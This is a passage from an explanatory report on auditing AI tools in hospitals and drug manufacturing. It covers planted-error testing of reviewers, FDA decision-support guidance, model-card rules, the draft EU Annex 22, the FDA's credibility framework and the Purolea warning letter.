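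A randomised trial offers some evidence that warnings about uncertainty help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training received six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be small, and it is unclear from the trial which part of the display produced it.

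The traffic light averaged the ratings of three LLMs from different families. Like any automated checker, it will work less well on errors that those LLMs share with the adviser, and a green light beside such an error might make a doctor more confident in it. Chanda and colleagues propose other designs that nobody has tested in this setting, such as a warning when the search for evidence was weak and a required check before a doctor changes her answer.

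A hospital can measure the catch rate (*c*) directly by planting test cases. It could add a wrong dose recommendation for an invented patient to a pharmacist's queue, block any resulting order automatically, and tell her afterwards that it was a test. A precise estimate requires many such cases. A pharmacist who catches 7 of 10 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 79 per cent. If she reviews 50 recommendations a day and one in every 100 is a planted error, she would need 200 working days to see 100 planted errors.

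Planting errors more often would show sooner whether a reviewer catches them, but it might make her unusually alert. ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half the cases in Qazi's trial, and 30 per cent of the later suggestions to radiologists in Dratsch's trial were wrong. Real tools may be wrong in one case in a hundred or fewer, so people may be less vigilant on the ward than in a trial. The trials show that planted errors can be used to measure how well people catch mistakes, but not that a programme of planting errors makes people better at catching them.

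Override rates take less work to collect but are much easier to misread. Suppose a tool recommends the wrong dose in 2 of 100 cases. One doctor overrides both errors, and another accepts both and overrides two correct doses. Both doctors have an override rate of 2 per cent. An auditor can tell them apart only if someone independently reviews a sample of overridden and accepted recommendations.

An auditor who knows the tool's error rate can learn from an override rate of zero. If the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time and a doctor catches 70 per cent of its errors, 1,000 recommendations should lead to about 14 justified overrides. The chance of seeing none is less than one in a million. Nobody at the packaging site knew the tool's error rate, so the quality team's unbroken run of approvals looked like success.

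Limiting workload should also help, although the evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a 10-second countdown on half of the assessments. Participants abandoned right answers for wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. A countdown in an online experiment also differs from the workload of a long shift. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, which suggests that a hospital should count the time needed to check a recommendation as well as the number of recommendations.

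One way to free that time is to send fewer cases to review. Guo and colleagues calculated that confident predictions of cancer could have replaced a second pathologist's review for 68.8 per cent of 250 biopsies, with no false positives. A first pathologist would still have signed off every case. The result is promising but limited, because even with all 172 predictions correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.7 per cent, and the researchers chose the cut-off score using the same patients.

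### What a signature shows

A signature or a click on "approve" shows that someone using a particular account accepted an output at a particular time, which is useful evidence of who took responsibility. It does not show that the person read the recommendation, had the information to check it or would have noticed an error.

Suppose two doctors each wrongly approve an AI tool's recommendation of 180 milligrams for a patient with failing kidneys. The first entered her own estimate of 80 milligrams, opened the laboratory result, read the tool's argument for the higher dose and was persuaded. The second approved the dose four seconds after the recommendation appeared. Their signatures look the same, but the hospital needs to fix different problems. It should ask why the tool's argument was so convincing to the first doctor, and whether the second had time to review anything.

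To tell them apart, an auditor needs the doctor's first estimate, the sources she opened, and the time she took. The time is suggestive at best, because a slow approval may only mean that she was interrupted. Results from planted cases can then show whether people in that department usually catch such errors. The draft Annex 22 takes a related approach for drug makers, treating reviewers' performance as something to monitor.

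Even a conscientious reviewer needs time and means to check a recommendation. The FDA takes this limit into account when it considers software for time-critical decisions. If the screen shows the second doctor neither the kidney result nor the guideline, making her wait two minutes before signing will not help her find the mistake.

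## What documentation would let an operator verify a recommendation?

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that recommends treatments from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision instead of replacing it. The developer must also intend the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

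A tool that meets all four conditions needs no FDA clearance before it goes on sale. The developer normally judges whether the tool qualifies, so a hospital that buys it may be the first outsider to check.

### What the FDA recommends

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January, lists what a developer should tell the professional to meet the fourth condition. The list is not binding, so developers may meet the condition in other ways.

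The developer should state the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. A doctor treating a child can then see that a tool for adults doesn't apply. The developer should also list the inputs the tool needs and explain how staff should obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. For a dosing tool, this could mean using a weight from the ward scales rather than one the patient remembers.

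The FDA also wants the developer to explain the method in plain language, such as a panel of experts, a statistical model or machine learning. The developer should describe the data in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether they represent her patients and whether the developer kept the validation data separate from the development data. When reporting the validation results, the developer should identify any groups in which the tool performs unevenly or has not been tested.

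Finally, the output itself should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any data that is missing, corrupted or unexpected. A doctor who reads "no kidney result since March" knows to order a new test.

Two of the FDA's examples, a cancer tool and a depression tool, differ mainly in their documentation. Both rank approved drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for patients like the one being treated. The FDA would not regulate the cancer tool as a device because it supplies the full study reports, shows which studies match the patient most closely and displays the drugs' warnings. The depression tool does none of this, so the FDA would regulate it as a device.

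A large dataset doesn't make up for missing details. In another example, a tool that fails the test suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The developer discloses the tool's purpose, users and outputs, but a doctor can't tell which facts it takes from the patient's record, whether the validation cases were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

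The FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, however good its documentation, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Sepsis alarms are therefore devices, as are tools that predict a heart problem within the next 24 hours. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against similar tools that predict less immediate heart risks. Device status lets the FDA demand evidence before a product goes on sale, when there is time to examine it.

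The FDA also warns developers against information overload. They should put the facts that matter most to the decision first and make further detail available. At two minutes a page, a 40-page validation report takes 80 minutes to read, which is too long for a doctor to spend before each prescription.

### Too demanding or too lax?

Developers disliked the previous version of the guidance, from 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", and that developers could not tell how to satisfy them without revealing proprietary information. According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 guidance also seemed to require a list of options even when only one treatment was appropriate. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had gone beyond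 the statute.

The FDA now accepts a more general summary of the method. It also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. But Covington notes that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate" or "time-critical". The FDA names AI as a possible method but doesn't explain how an AI product, such as a medical chatbot, could pass the test.

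Others worry that the FDA has become too permissive. In 2022 it treated any risk score for a specific disease as grounds for regulation, but it will now leave some of these scores unregulated. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the change but question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because a risk score that nobody has properly validated could harm patients. The FDA made the changes without first asking for public comment.

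A doctor can check a dose using the patient's details, a formula and the drug's label, so the developer doesn't need to reveal any code. For a learned model, the "basis" the law refers to could mean either the reasons behind one output or the evidence that similar outputs are usually right. The FDA asks for some of each, with validation results as evidence and, in the mammogram example, the key variables as reasons. A developer can supply good validation results, but a list of influential variables is much weaker evidence, for the same reasons as any other feature attribution.

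### The system and the case

Most of the documentation the FDA recommends describes the system and stays the same for every patient. System documents include instructions for use, validation summaries and model cards. Model cards, a format Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly describe a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Case documents show the inputs, sources and working behind one recommendation. A hospital needs both system and case documents because they reveal different errors.

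| Error | Documents about the system | Documents about this recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the tool on dialysis patients | Reveal the gap | Show that this patient is on dialysis |
| The training data came from a different kind of site | Reveal it | Look normal |
| A drug's manufacturer paid for the tool that recommends it | Reveal it | Look normal |
| The chart contains another patient's weight | Cannot reveal it | Show a weight that the doctor can compare with the patient |
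| The kidney result is out of date | State how recent it must be | Show its date |
| The tool used last year's drug label | Name the label as a source | Show which edition it used |
| The tool multiplied wrongly | Cannot reveal it | Show the working |

In the dialysis case, the doctor needs both kinds of document to see that the tool doesn't suit her patient. At the packaging site where an AI tool underrated deviations, a model card stating that the training data came from a sterile plant could have warned the quality team. A page about each deviation probably would not have, because each proposal looked reasonable on its own.

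### Model cards in American health records

For nearly two years, US rules have required system documents for many hospital tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Developers don't have to join, but more than 96 per cent of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

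In late 2023, ONC adopted a rule that The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers whose certified software offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 "source attributes". These include who built the tool, who paid for it, its intended use, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the descriptions must be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link.

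In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish these model-card requirements. According to Reed Smith, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In a 2026 comment letter, California Attorney General Rob Bonta compared the cards to nutrition labels. HealthLeaders reports that he called the requirement one of the most significant federal guardrails on AI in healthcare.

ONC went ahead and published the final rule, known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep the source attributes up to date, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The $1.55 billion is the department's estimate of savings from the whole rule, which also drops many older requirements. The EHR Association (2026),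 which represents makers of record software, broadly welcomed the rule.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says the model-card duties end on 28 December 2026. It lists ONC's reasons for removing them: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, some arguing that the cards' real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams.

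ONC is probably right about clinicians, because a doctor can't use a model card to check her patient's weight and so has little reason to open one on a ward round. Even if clinicians rarely open the card, a committee needs it to choose a tool, and an auditor needs it to compare the tool's later performance with the developer's promises. Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because many tools inside record software fall outside its device review. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A hospital should also compare the stated performance with results from its own patients, because a developer can fill in all 31 attributes and still be wrong.

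### A dose that a doctor can recompute

Suppose a tool recommends a reduced dose of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for an 80-year-old man with atrial fibrillation. He weighs 60 kilograms, and his blood contains 1.5 milligrams per decilitre of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The tool cites the drug's US label, under which the daily dose for this condition drops from 20 to 15 milligrams when the kidneys clear 50 millilitres of blood per minute or less.

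The doctor can estimate a man's clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

= (60 × 60) / (72 × 1.5) ≈ 33 millilitres per minute.

This takes her less than a minute on a phone. She then opens the current label to confirm the cut-off and check that it applies to atrial fibrillation, because the drug has other doses for other uses. The FDA recommends that software give users a way to reach up-to-date information, such as a direct link to a trusted source of drug labels.

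The formula also shows her which errors would matter. If the other values are right, the dose changes only if the man weighs more than 90 kilograms or his creatinine is below 1.0. A five-kilogram error on the scale would not change the dose, but using an old blood test could, because a creatinine of 0.9 from last month would give a clearance of 56 and the full dose.

Recomputing the number does not show that the formula suits the patient. Cockcroft-Gault assumes that creatinine is stable. If this man's level was 0.9 yesterday, his kidneys may be clearing far less than 33 millilitres per minute today, because creatinine takes time to build up after the kidneys fail. The doctor therefore needs his earlier results as well as the latest one.

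The rule must also be the one for the drug being prescribed. The US label for apixaban, a similar drug, calls for a reduced dose in atrial fibrillation when a patient meets at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 or more. It doesn't use clearance to set this dose. This man meets all three conditions. A man of 79 who weighs 61 kilograms and has the same creatinine meets only one, so he should get the full dose, although his clearance is almost the same, at about 34. A tool that applied rivaroxaban's rule to him would calculate his clearance correctly but wrongly recommend a reduced dose.

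### A score that nobody can recompute by hand

Suppose a second tool reads 200 items in the man's record and gives him a 12 per cent chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. The hospital sends a nurse to visit patients who score above 20 per cent. His doctor can't calculate a learned function of 200 inputs by hand, and just checking the inputs would take 50 minutes at 15 seconds each.

She can instead ask what happened to earlier patients with similar scores. Suppose 1,000 patients scored about 12 per cent and 118 of them returned. The tool is then well calibrated at that level overall. But if 200 of the 1,000 were over 75 with poor kidney function, and 44 of those 200 returned, their rate was 22 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 17 to 28). The score is then probably too low for patients like him, and he may need the visit.

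Showing similar cases can also mislead the operator. If the screen shows ten similar patients, two of whom returned, the true return rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 56 per cent. The developer should state how many cases there are and how the software chose them. The developer should also define "similar" in advance, because by trying enough definitions it could find a group to support almost any score.

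Missing data can make a score useless for a particular patient. Suppose 40 of the man's 200 items are blank and the software has filled them with average values. If replacing those averages with plausible low and high values gives scores from 7 to 31 per cent, the hospital can't use the score to decide about the nurse. The doctor may be able to fill the most important gap with one question, such as whether the man lives alone.

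Even with complete data, she can learn only whether 12 per cent is right on average for patients like him. This gives her much less assurance than she has about the dose, and the screen should make the difference clear.

### One page for one recommendation

The page below covers the rivaroxaban recommendation. It shows the doctor only what she needs to check the advice, and the full decision record is stored for investigators. Ordinary code should fill in the page directly from the laboratory results, the scales and the drug label, because a language model that misread the chart could repeat its mistake on the page.

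| Field | Example entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Rivaroxaban 15 mg by mouth once a day with the evening meal, for atrial fibrillation | The doctor needs the exact dose and purpose to check them |
| Expiry | At the next creatinine result, or after 24 hours | Advice can go out of date before anyone reads it |
| Main inputs | Age 80; 60 kg (ward scales, today); creatinine 1.5 mg/dL (laboratory, 07:40) | She can compare them with the patient and the laboratory's system |
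| Basis | Can be recomputed: clearance 33 mL/min, cut-off 50 | She can repeat the calculation |
| Source | US drug label, with edition date and a link to the dosing section | She can see whether it is current and covers this use |
| What would change the advice | Weight above 90 kg or creatinine below 1.0 mg/dL | She can concentrate on the errors that matter |
| Missing or doubtful | No earlier creatinine; medicines taken at home not confirmed | She may know or be able to find out |
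| Fit | For adults with atrial fibrillation who are not on dialysis; link to the model card | She can see whether the tool suits this patient |
| Harm if wrong | Too much: bleeding. Too little: stroke | She can judge how much checking the decision deserves |
| Version and record number | Version 4.1, record 20718 | An auditor can find the full record and other affected patients |
| Doctor's check | Creatinine confirmed, clearance recomputed, advice accepted | An auditor can see what she verified as well as what she approved |

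For the score of 12 per cent, the basis field would contain "cannot be recomputed" and the results for similar patients. The field for what would change the advice would contain the range from 7 to 31 per cent.

On a small screen, the recommended action, the main inputs, the basis for the recommendation and any missing facts should come first, with the rest one click away. The FDA notes that developers may need usability tests to check whether professionals can review that basis. A hospital could run its own test by adding pages for invented patients, each with a wrong creatinine value, to see whether staff notice the error.

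The vial inspector's gate removes a rejected vial before anyone could read a page about it, so a quality reviewer would read the page afterwards. The inputs would be the photographs and the latest camera check, and the basis might be a score of 0.41 against a threshold of 0.30. She can't recompute the score, but she can examine the vial under a microscope, so the page should give the vial's location. The system should also produce pages for a random sample of accepted vials, because wrongly accepting a vial is the more dangerous error.

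For control-room advice, such as stopping a pump, the page also needs the time left to act, a reading from a second sensor, how to reverse the step and a safe alternative. An engineer with 20 minutes can check another pressure gauge and telephone a colleague, but one with 20 seconds may only have time to read the action, the reading that prompted it and how to undo it. When time is that short, the company has to do most of the checking beforehand, by deciding when the system may give such advice, and keep the full page for later review.

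## How is AI audited in drug development and manufacturing?

Drug inspectors checked records of individual decisions long before factories used AI. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines, requires a company to show who carried out each important step in making a batch, when, and with what result. If a record is missing, inspectors generally assume the step was not done.

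### The records inspectors already expect

Inspectors judge a record by five properties, abbreviated ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Suppose a worker weighs an ingredient at 09:12, jots the weight on a scrap of paper and copies it into the batch record at the end of her shift. The number may be accurate, but the entry isn't contemporaneous, and if she throws the scrap away, the original is gone.

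Regulators applied these ideas to computers. In the United States, a 1997 regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, requires an audit trail, which is a secure, time-stamped log that the computer writes automatically when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A new entry may not hide the old one. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The EU's Annex 11, on computerised systems, has similar rules. It also expects companies to document the reason for a change and to review their audit trails regularly, although they may use a risk assessment to decide where they need an audit trail.

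Manufacturers also need a quality unit, a department with the authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and finished batches. In the EU, a named expert called the Qualified Person certifies each batch before sale. US companies must keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires. For a vial with a two-year shelf life, that means at least three years, compared with a minimum of six months for logs under the EU AI Act.

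Suppose a night-shift technician raises the vial inspector's rejection threshold from 0.30 to 0.45 because the line is rejecting too many vials, and the day shift changes it back. The audit trail shows both changes and who made them. If 40,000 vials were inspected in between, the quality reviewer needs to find those that scored between 0.30 and 0.45, because the system would normally have rejected them. She can do this only if the system stored every vial's score. Part 11's audit trail covers what people do to records, but it doesn't have to explain why a model gave a vial a particular score.

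### The vial inspector under the draft Annex 22

The draft Annex 22 adds rules for AI to Annex 11. Some resemble questions that Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector, was putting to companies years earlier. His *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications* (2021) asks what evidence shows that no test data had already been used in training. He is now rapporteur of the group drafting the annex, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026).

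Under the PIC/S text, a manufacturer first describes the model's intended use, including the common and rare variations in its input. For the vial inspector, the description might cover clear 10-millilitre vials from two glass suppliers on line 4, and the cracks, particles, bad seals and harmless air bubbles they may have. An expert in the process has to approve the description before acceptance testing starts. The manufacturer then divides the possible inputs into subgroups, for example by type of defect, equipment or site. If the company with the deviation tool had done this, it would have seen that it had no test data for its packaging site.

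The manufacturer must also set the acceptance criteria before the test, no lower than the performance of the process that the model replaces. Suppose it slips 200 cracked vials into ordinary trays and its human inspectors miss six, or 3 per cent. If the model catches all 99 cracked vials in a test, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 3 per cent. But with only six misses in 200, the inspectors' true miss rate could plausibly be from 1.1 to 6.4 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the model misses fewer than 1.1 per cent, the manufacturer would need to test it on about 270 cracked vials without a miss.

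Each subgroup also has to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence". Four types of defect and three sizes of vial make 12 subgroups, which would require 1,188 defective vials at 99 per subgroup. A good model could still easily fail. One that misses 1 per cent of defects has only a 37 per cent chance of catching all 99 defective vials in a subgroup, and almost no chance of doing so in all 12. Manufacturers will therefore need larger tests that allow a few misses. They may also be tempted to merge subgroups, so an auditor should ask who defined the subgroups and whether the test results were already known at the time.

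The rules on test data are the strictest part of the draft. The manufacturer can collect the data after training has finished or set some aside beforehand. If it sets data aside, the developers must never have had access to it, the system must log every access, and no copies may exist elsewhere. A vial used in training generally can't be used in the final test, even in a new photograph. The company must record which data it used for testing, when and how many times, which helps an auditor spot a developer who kept testing new versions of the model on the same vials. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the model, although a firm too small to separate the two jobs may pair such a person with a colleague who hasn't seen it.

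During testing, the system should log the model's confidence in each output and record which features of each image contributed to its classification, using heat maps or methods such as Shapley values. Someone must then review whether those features are relevant. But the draft does not explicitly require the system to store a score or a heat map for each vial it inspects in production, so a manufacturer could follow these clauses and still be unable to say how the model scored a cracked vial that reached a patient. Storing an identifier and a score for each of 100,000 vials would take only a few megabytes.

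If the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it label the case "undecided". A vial inspection model might accept vials that score below 0.10, reject those at 0.30 or above, and send the rest to a person. If 2 per cent of a run of 100,000 fall in the middle, that person must examine 2,000 vials, which takes about five and a half hours at 10 seconds each. This review can catch cracked vials that score in the middle range, but the model would still accept a cracked vial that scored 0.02 without sending it to a person.

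Once the system is in use, any change to the model, the line or the vials must go through change control, a formal procedure in which the company documents the change and decides whether to retest. If the company switches glass suppliers and decides not to retest, it must justify that decision. It must also be able to detect unauthorised changes to the model.

The draft distinguishes between monitoring whether the inputs still resemble those in the intended use, for instance by tracking average image brightness, and monitoring whether the model still performs well. The rejection rate is a poor guide to performance. Suppose the system normally rejects 95 of the 100 cracked vials in a run, along with 400 good ones. As a lamp ages, the system catches only 75 of the cracked vials, but new shadows make it reject 420 good ones, so the total is still 495. Passing known cracked vials through the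 line each morning would reveal the problem.

The last rules concern people who act on a model's output, such as a quality team reviewing proposed classifications of deviations. If the company has tested the model less because a person will check its output, it must monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. For critical processes, the person may have to check every output. In Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who described the packaging site, describes this as trading some testing of the model for monitoring of the reviewer. He says most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

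Relying on human review to justify less testing can let too many errors through. Suppose light testing establishes only that a tool is wrong in at most 5 per cent of cases, and reviewers catch 30 per cent of its errors, which is in the range that physicians and pathologists achieved in trials. Up to 3.5 per cent of the final classifications could still be wrong. A company should measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it reduces testing.

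### The dispute over adaptive and generative models

The draft gives no reasons for keeping adaptive models, probabilistic models and generative AI, including LLMs, out of critical uses, but its other rules suggest some. One is that a test provides evidence only about the version tested. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) makes the same point about validation in general, which depends on the system in later use being sufficiently connected to the one engineers tested.

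Drapeau's commentary, though sceptical that the ban will survive, gives inspectors four more arguments, because it identifies four controls in the draft that LLMs would have trouble meeting:

- A manufacturer can't prove that its test cases were new to a model whose training data it has never seen.
- A model's account of its reasons is simply more output.
- The probability a model gives its next word is not the probability that its statement is true, so "undecided" may not appear when it should.
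- A provider can change a hosted model without the manufacturer knowing, and nobody can put an unnoticed change through change control.

Industry replies that GMP has always allowed for variation. Tests that measure a drug's strength on living cells never give exactly the same result twice, and people's work varies from day to day. Companies manage this variation by setting limits, training people and monitoring the results. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked for permission to use LLMs even in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supports it, according to EMA (2026).

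Drapeau suggests modeling such a framework on how manufacturers test sterile filling. Workers run the line as usual but fill the vials with a nutrient broth instead of the drug, and the company checks whether anything grows. This tests the equipment and the people together. A company could likewise qualify one reviewer to use one version of an AI system for one defined task, and repeat the test whenever the reviewer, version or task changed. The reviewer would have to show that she can spot an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. Drapeau concedes that this is harder than qualifying a worker on a filling line, because the worker can see the process she is performing, while the reviewer sees only a finished text.

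Determinism guarantees less than the draft's emphasis on it suggests. Suppose a frozen, deterministic model was trained without examples of hairline cracks near the neck of a vial, and 100 vials with such cracks come down the line in a year. It may accept all 100. A probabilistic model that catches these cracks nine times out of ten would accept about 10. The deterministic model's misses are easier to reproduce and investigate once someone has discovered them, but its consistency doesn't help anyone discover them.

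The draft bans LLMs by name, including those that would meet its definition of deterministic output. Engineers can now make a frozen LLM give identical answers to identical inputs on servers they control, so the argument from reproducibility doesn't apply to such a model. The ban is easiest to defend for hosted models that the provider can change at will. For an LLM that the manufacturer has frozen and runs itself, the stronger objections are that its training data is unknown and its confidence scores are unreliable. A company might answer both objections by testing the model on a large set of documents written after its training ended. The ban has little effect on vial inspection, because a frozen image model can do that job.

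The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, alongside revisions of Annex 11 and Chapter 4, which covers documentation, and drew about 1,300 comments. EMA told industry in February that it expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026 and that regulators did not yet have a position on the requests made at the meeting.

The workshop that followed had an open session on 30 June and a closed one for the drafting group on 1 July. The agenda listed speakers from industry and professional associations for all six topics, although the agency had also invited academics and other regulators. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for experts. Many concern guardrails, which are checks around a model that block or flag bad outputs. The agency asked how far guardrails can reliably prevent fabricated data, how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes,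 and who could audit them if they run on a supplier's cloud. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three texts as works in progress on 25 November 2026. Drapeau reports that the inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year, so publication could come later. Until then, the 2025 wording shows what inspectors are thinking but is not binding. Annex 11 and the rest of GMP already apply to an AI system on a production line.

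### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's approach starts from the question that a model helps to answer. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from January of that year, covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, from animal studies to manufacturing. It leaves out drug discovery and purely administrative uses. The company works through seven steps:

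1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible enough for that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk depends on the model's influence, which is its weight relative to the other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug to determine whether it meets the volume specification. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the model's influence is low because the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before release. The model risk is therefore medium.

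This reasoning holds when a pump underfills a whole batch, because almost any sample would reveal the fault. It is weaker when faults are scattered. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 50 will contain no underfilled vials 95 per cent of the time. Cracks are usually scattered, so a manufacturer that used its spot check to rate a crack-detecting model as having low influence would be misapplying the example. The model would be the only evidence for nearly every vial, so its risk should be rated high. An auditor can test any such rating by asking whether the other evidence would catch the errors the model is likely to make.

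The FDA rates its clinical example as high risk. The drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The model alone would make this decision, and a participant it misjudged could have the reaction away from medical care. For example, if 10 of 500 participants would have the reaction and the model identified nine of them, the tenth would be sent home.

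If a company's evidence is inadequate at the seventh step, it can strengthen the testing, add development data, introduce other controls or change the modelling approach. It can also reduce the model's influence by using other evidence, such as a doctor's separate assessment of each participant. If none of this is enough, the company has to change or abandon the proposed use.

For high-risk models, the FDA may request details of the model's structure, its training data, the source of the labels and the independence of the test data. Every performance figure should come with a confidence interval. If a person will act on the output, the company should evaluate the person and the model together, because people often follow wrong advice. The company may submit the final report to the agency with an application or keep it for inspectors to request.

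Unlike the draft Annex 22, the FDA's draft does not exclude adaptive models. The FDA expects manufacturers to anticipate that a model may change itself, to monitor its performance, and to report changes that affect performance where existing rules require it. The same adaptive model could therefore be acceptable in an American factory but not for critical uses in Europe. Factories that export to the EU must meet EU rules wherever they are, so a company that supplies both markets from one line would have to follow the stricter EU text.

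FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* says that the guidance was still a draft in mid-2026 and that the agency's drug centre drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. The FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer have since left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as its contact at the drug centre, said it was unclear who now leads the FDA-wide work. The agency now calls the technology "super intelligence", under an executive order cited on its new web hub (FDA, 2026), so a search for a final version of the guidance may need to include that term.

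In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. They include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and management of the model throughout its life. The FDA describes them as principles that developers "can consider", so an inspector could not cite a company for breaking one. The agencies are also working on a shared glossary, which would help auditors because US and European drafts use some terms differently. The draft Annex 22, for example, uses "validation" to mean tuning a model during development, a sense that the FDA's draft expressly avoids.

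Neither agency is likely to specify every test. At the February meeting, European regulators warned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context, and said that companies remain responsible for compliance.

### Purolea and the requirement its AI never mentioned

The FDA used existing law to act against a company that relied too heavily on AI. In October 2025, inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Michigan. The company told them it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the instructions for making each product. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, found that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance. This violated a rule requiring the quality unit to approve or reject procedures and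 specifications.

The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, that is, without showing that its manufacturing process reliably produced drugs that met their specifications. The company replied that it hadn't known about this legal requirement because its AI agent "never told it was required".

Unlike the invented references in the replies to UK inspectors, this error was an omission, so reading the AI's documents more carefully might not have exposed it. Comparing them with the legal requirements would have exposed it. These requirements were easy to find, because the US manufacturing rules are public and the FDA publishes guidance on process validation.

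The FDA linked two of Purolea's failures to AI: the unreviewed documents and the missing process validation. Its letter doesn't give the date when Purolea began using AI, so readers can't tell from it which of the company's failures came first. Inspectors also found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed manufacturing to the outdoors. The company had released drugs without testing for microbes, and had not properly tested its ingredients, including some at risk of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, lacked the required approval. The FDA doesn't attribute these other failures to AI, and most would have been serious even if Purolea had never used it.

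The letter also does not identify an error in the AI-written specifications. The violation was the lack of review, and it would have been the same if a consultant had written them. The inspectors learned about the AI because the company told them, and a specification written by an AI agent may look no different from one written by a person. Auditors will usually have to ask how much of a company's paperwork comes from AI, then look for evidence that a qualified person checked it, such as corrections made before approval.

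If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear every output. The company had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter, but some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates. The FDA asked how Purolea would verify that these products met their specifications.

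## How is AI audited in hospitals and health insurance?

Hospitals have to learn how well an AI tool works from ordinary patients, because they can't deliberately cause sepsis to test an alarm the way a drug maker can crack a vial to check that its inspection system rejects it. Much of the evidence arrives only after staff have started using the tool.

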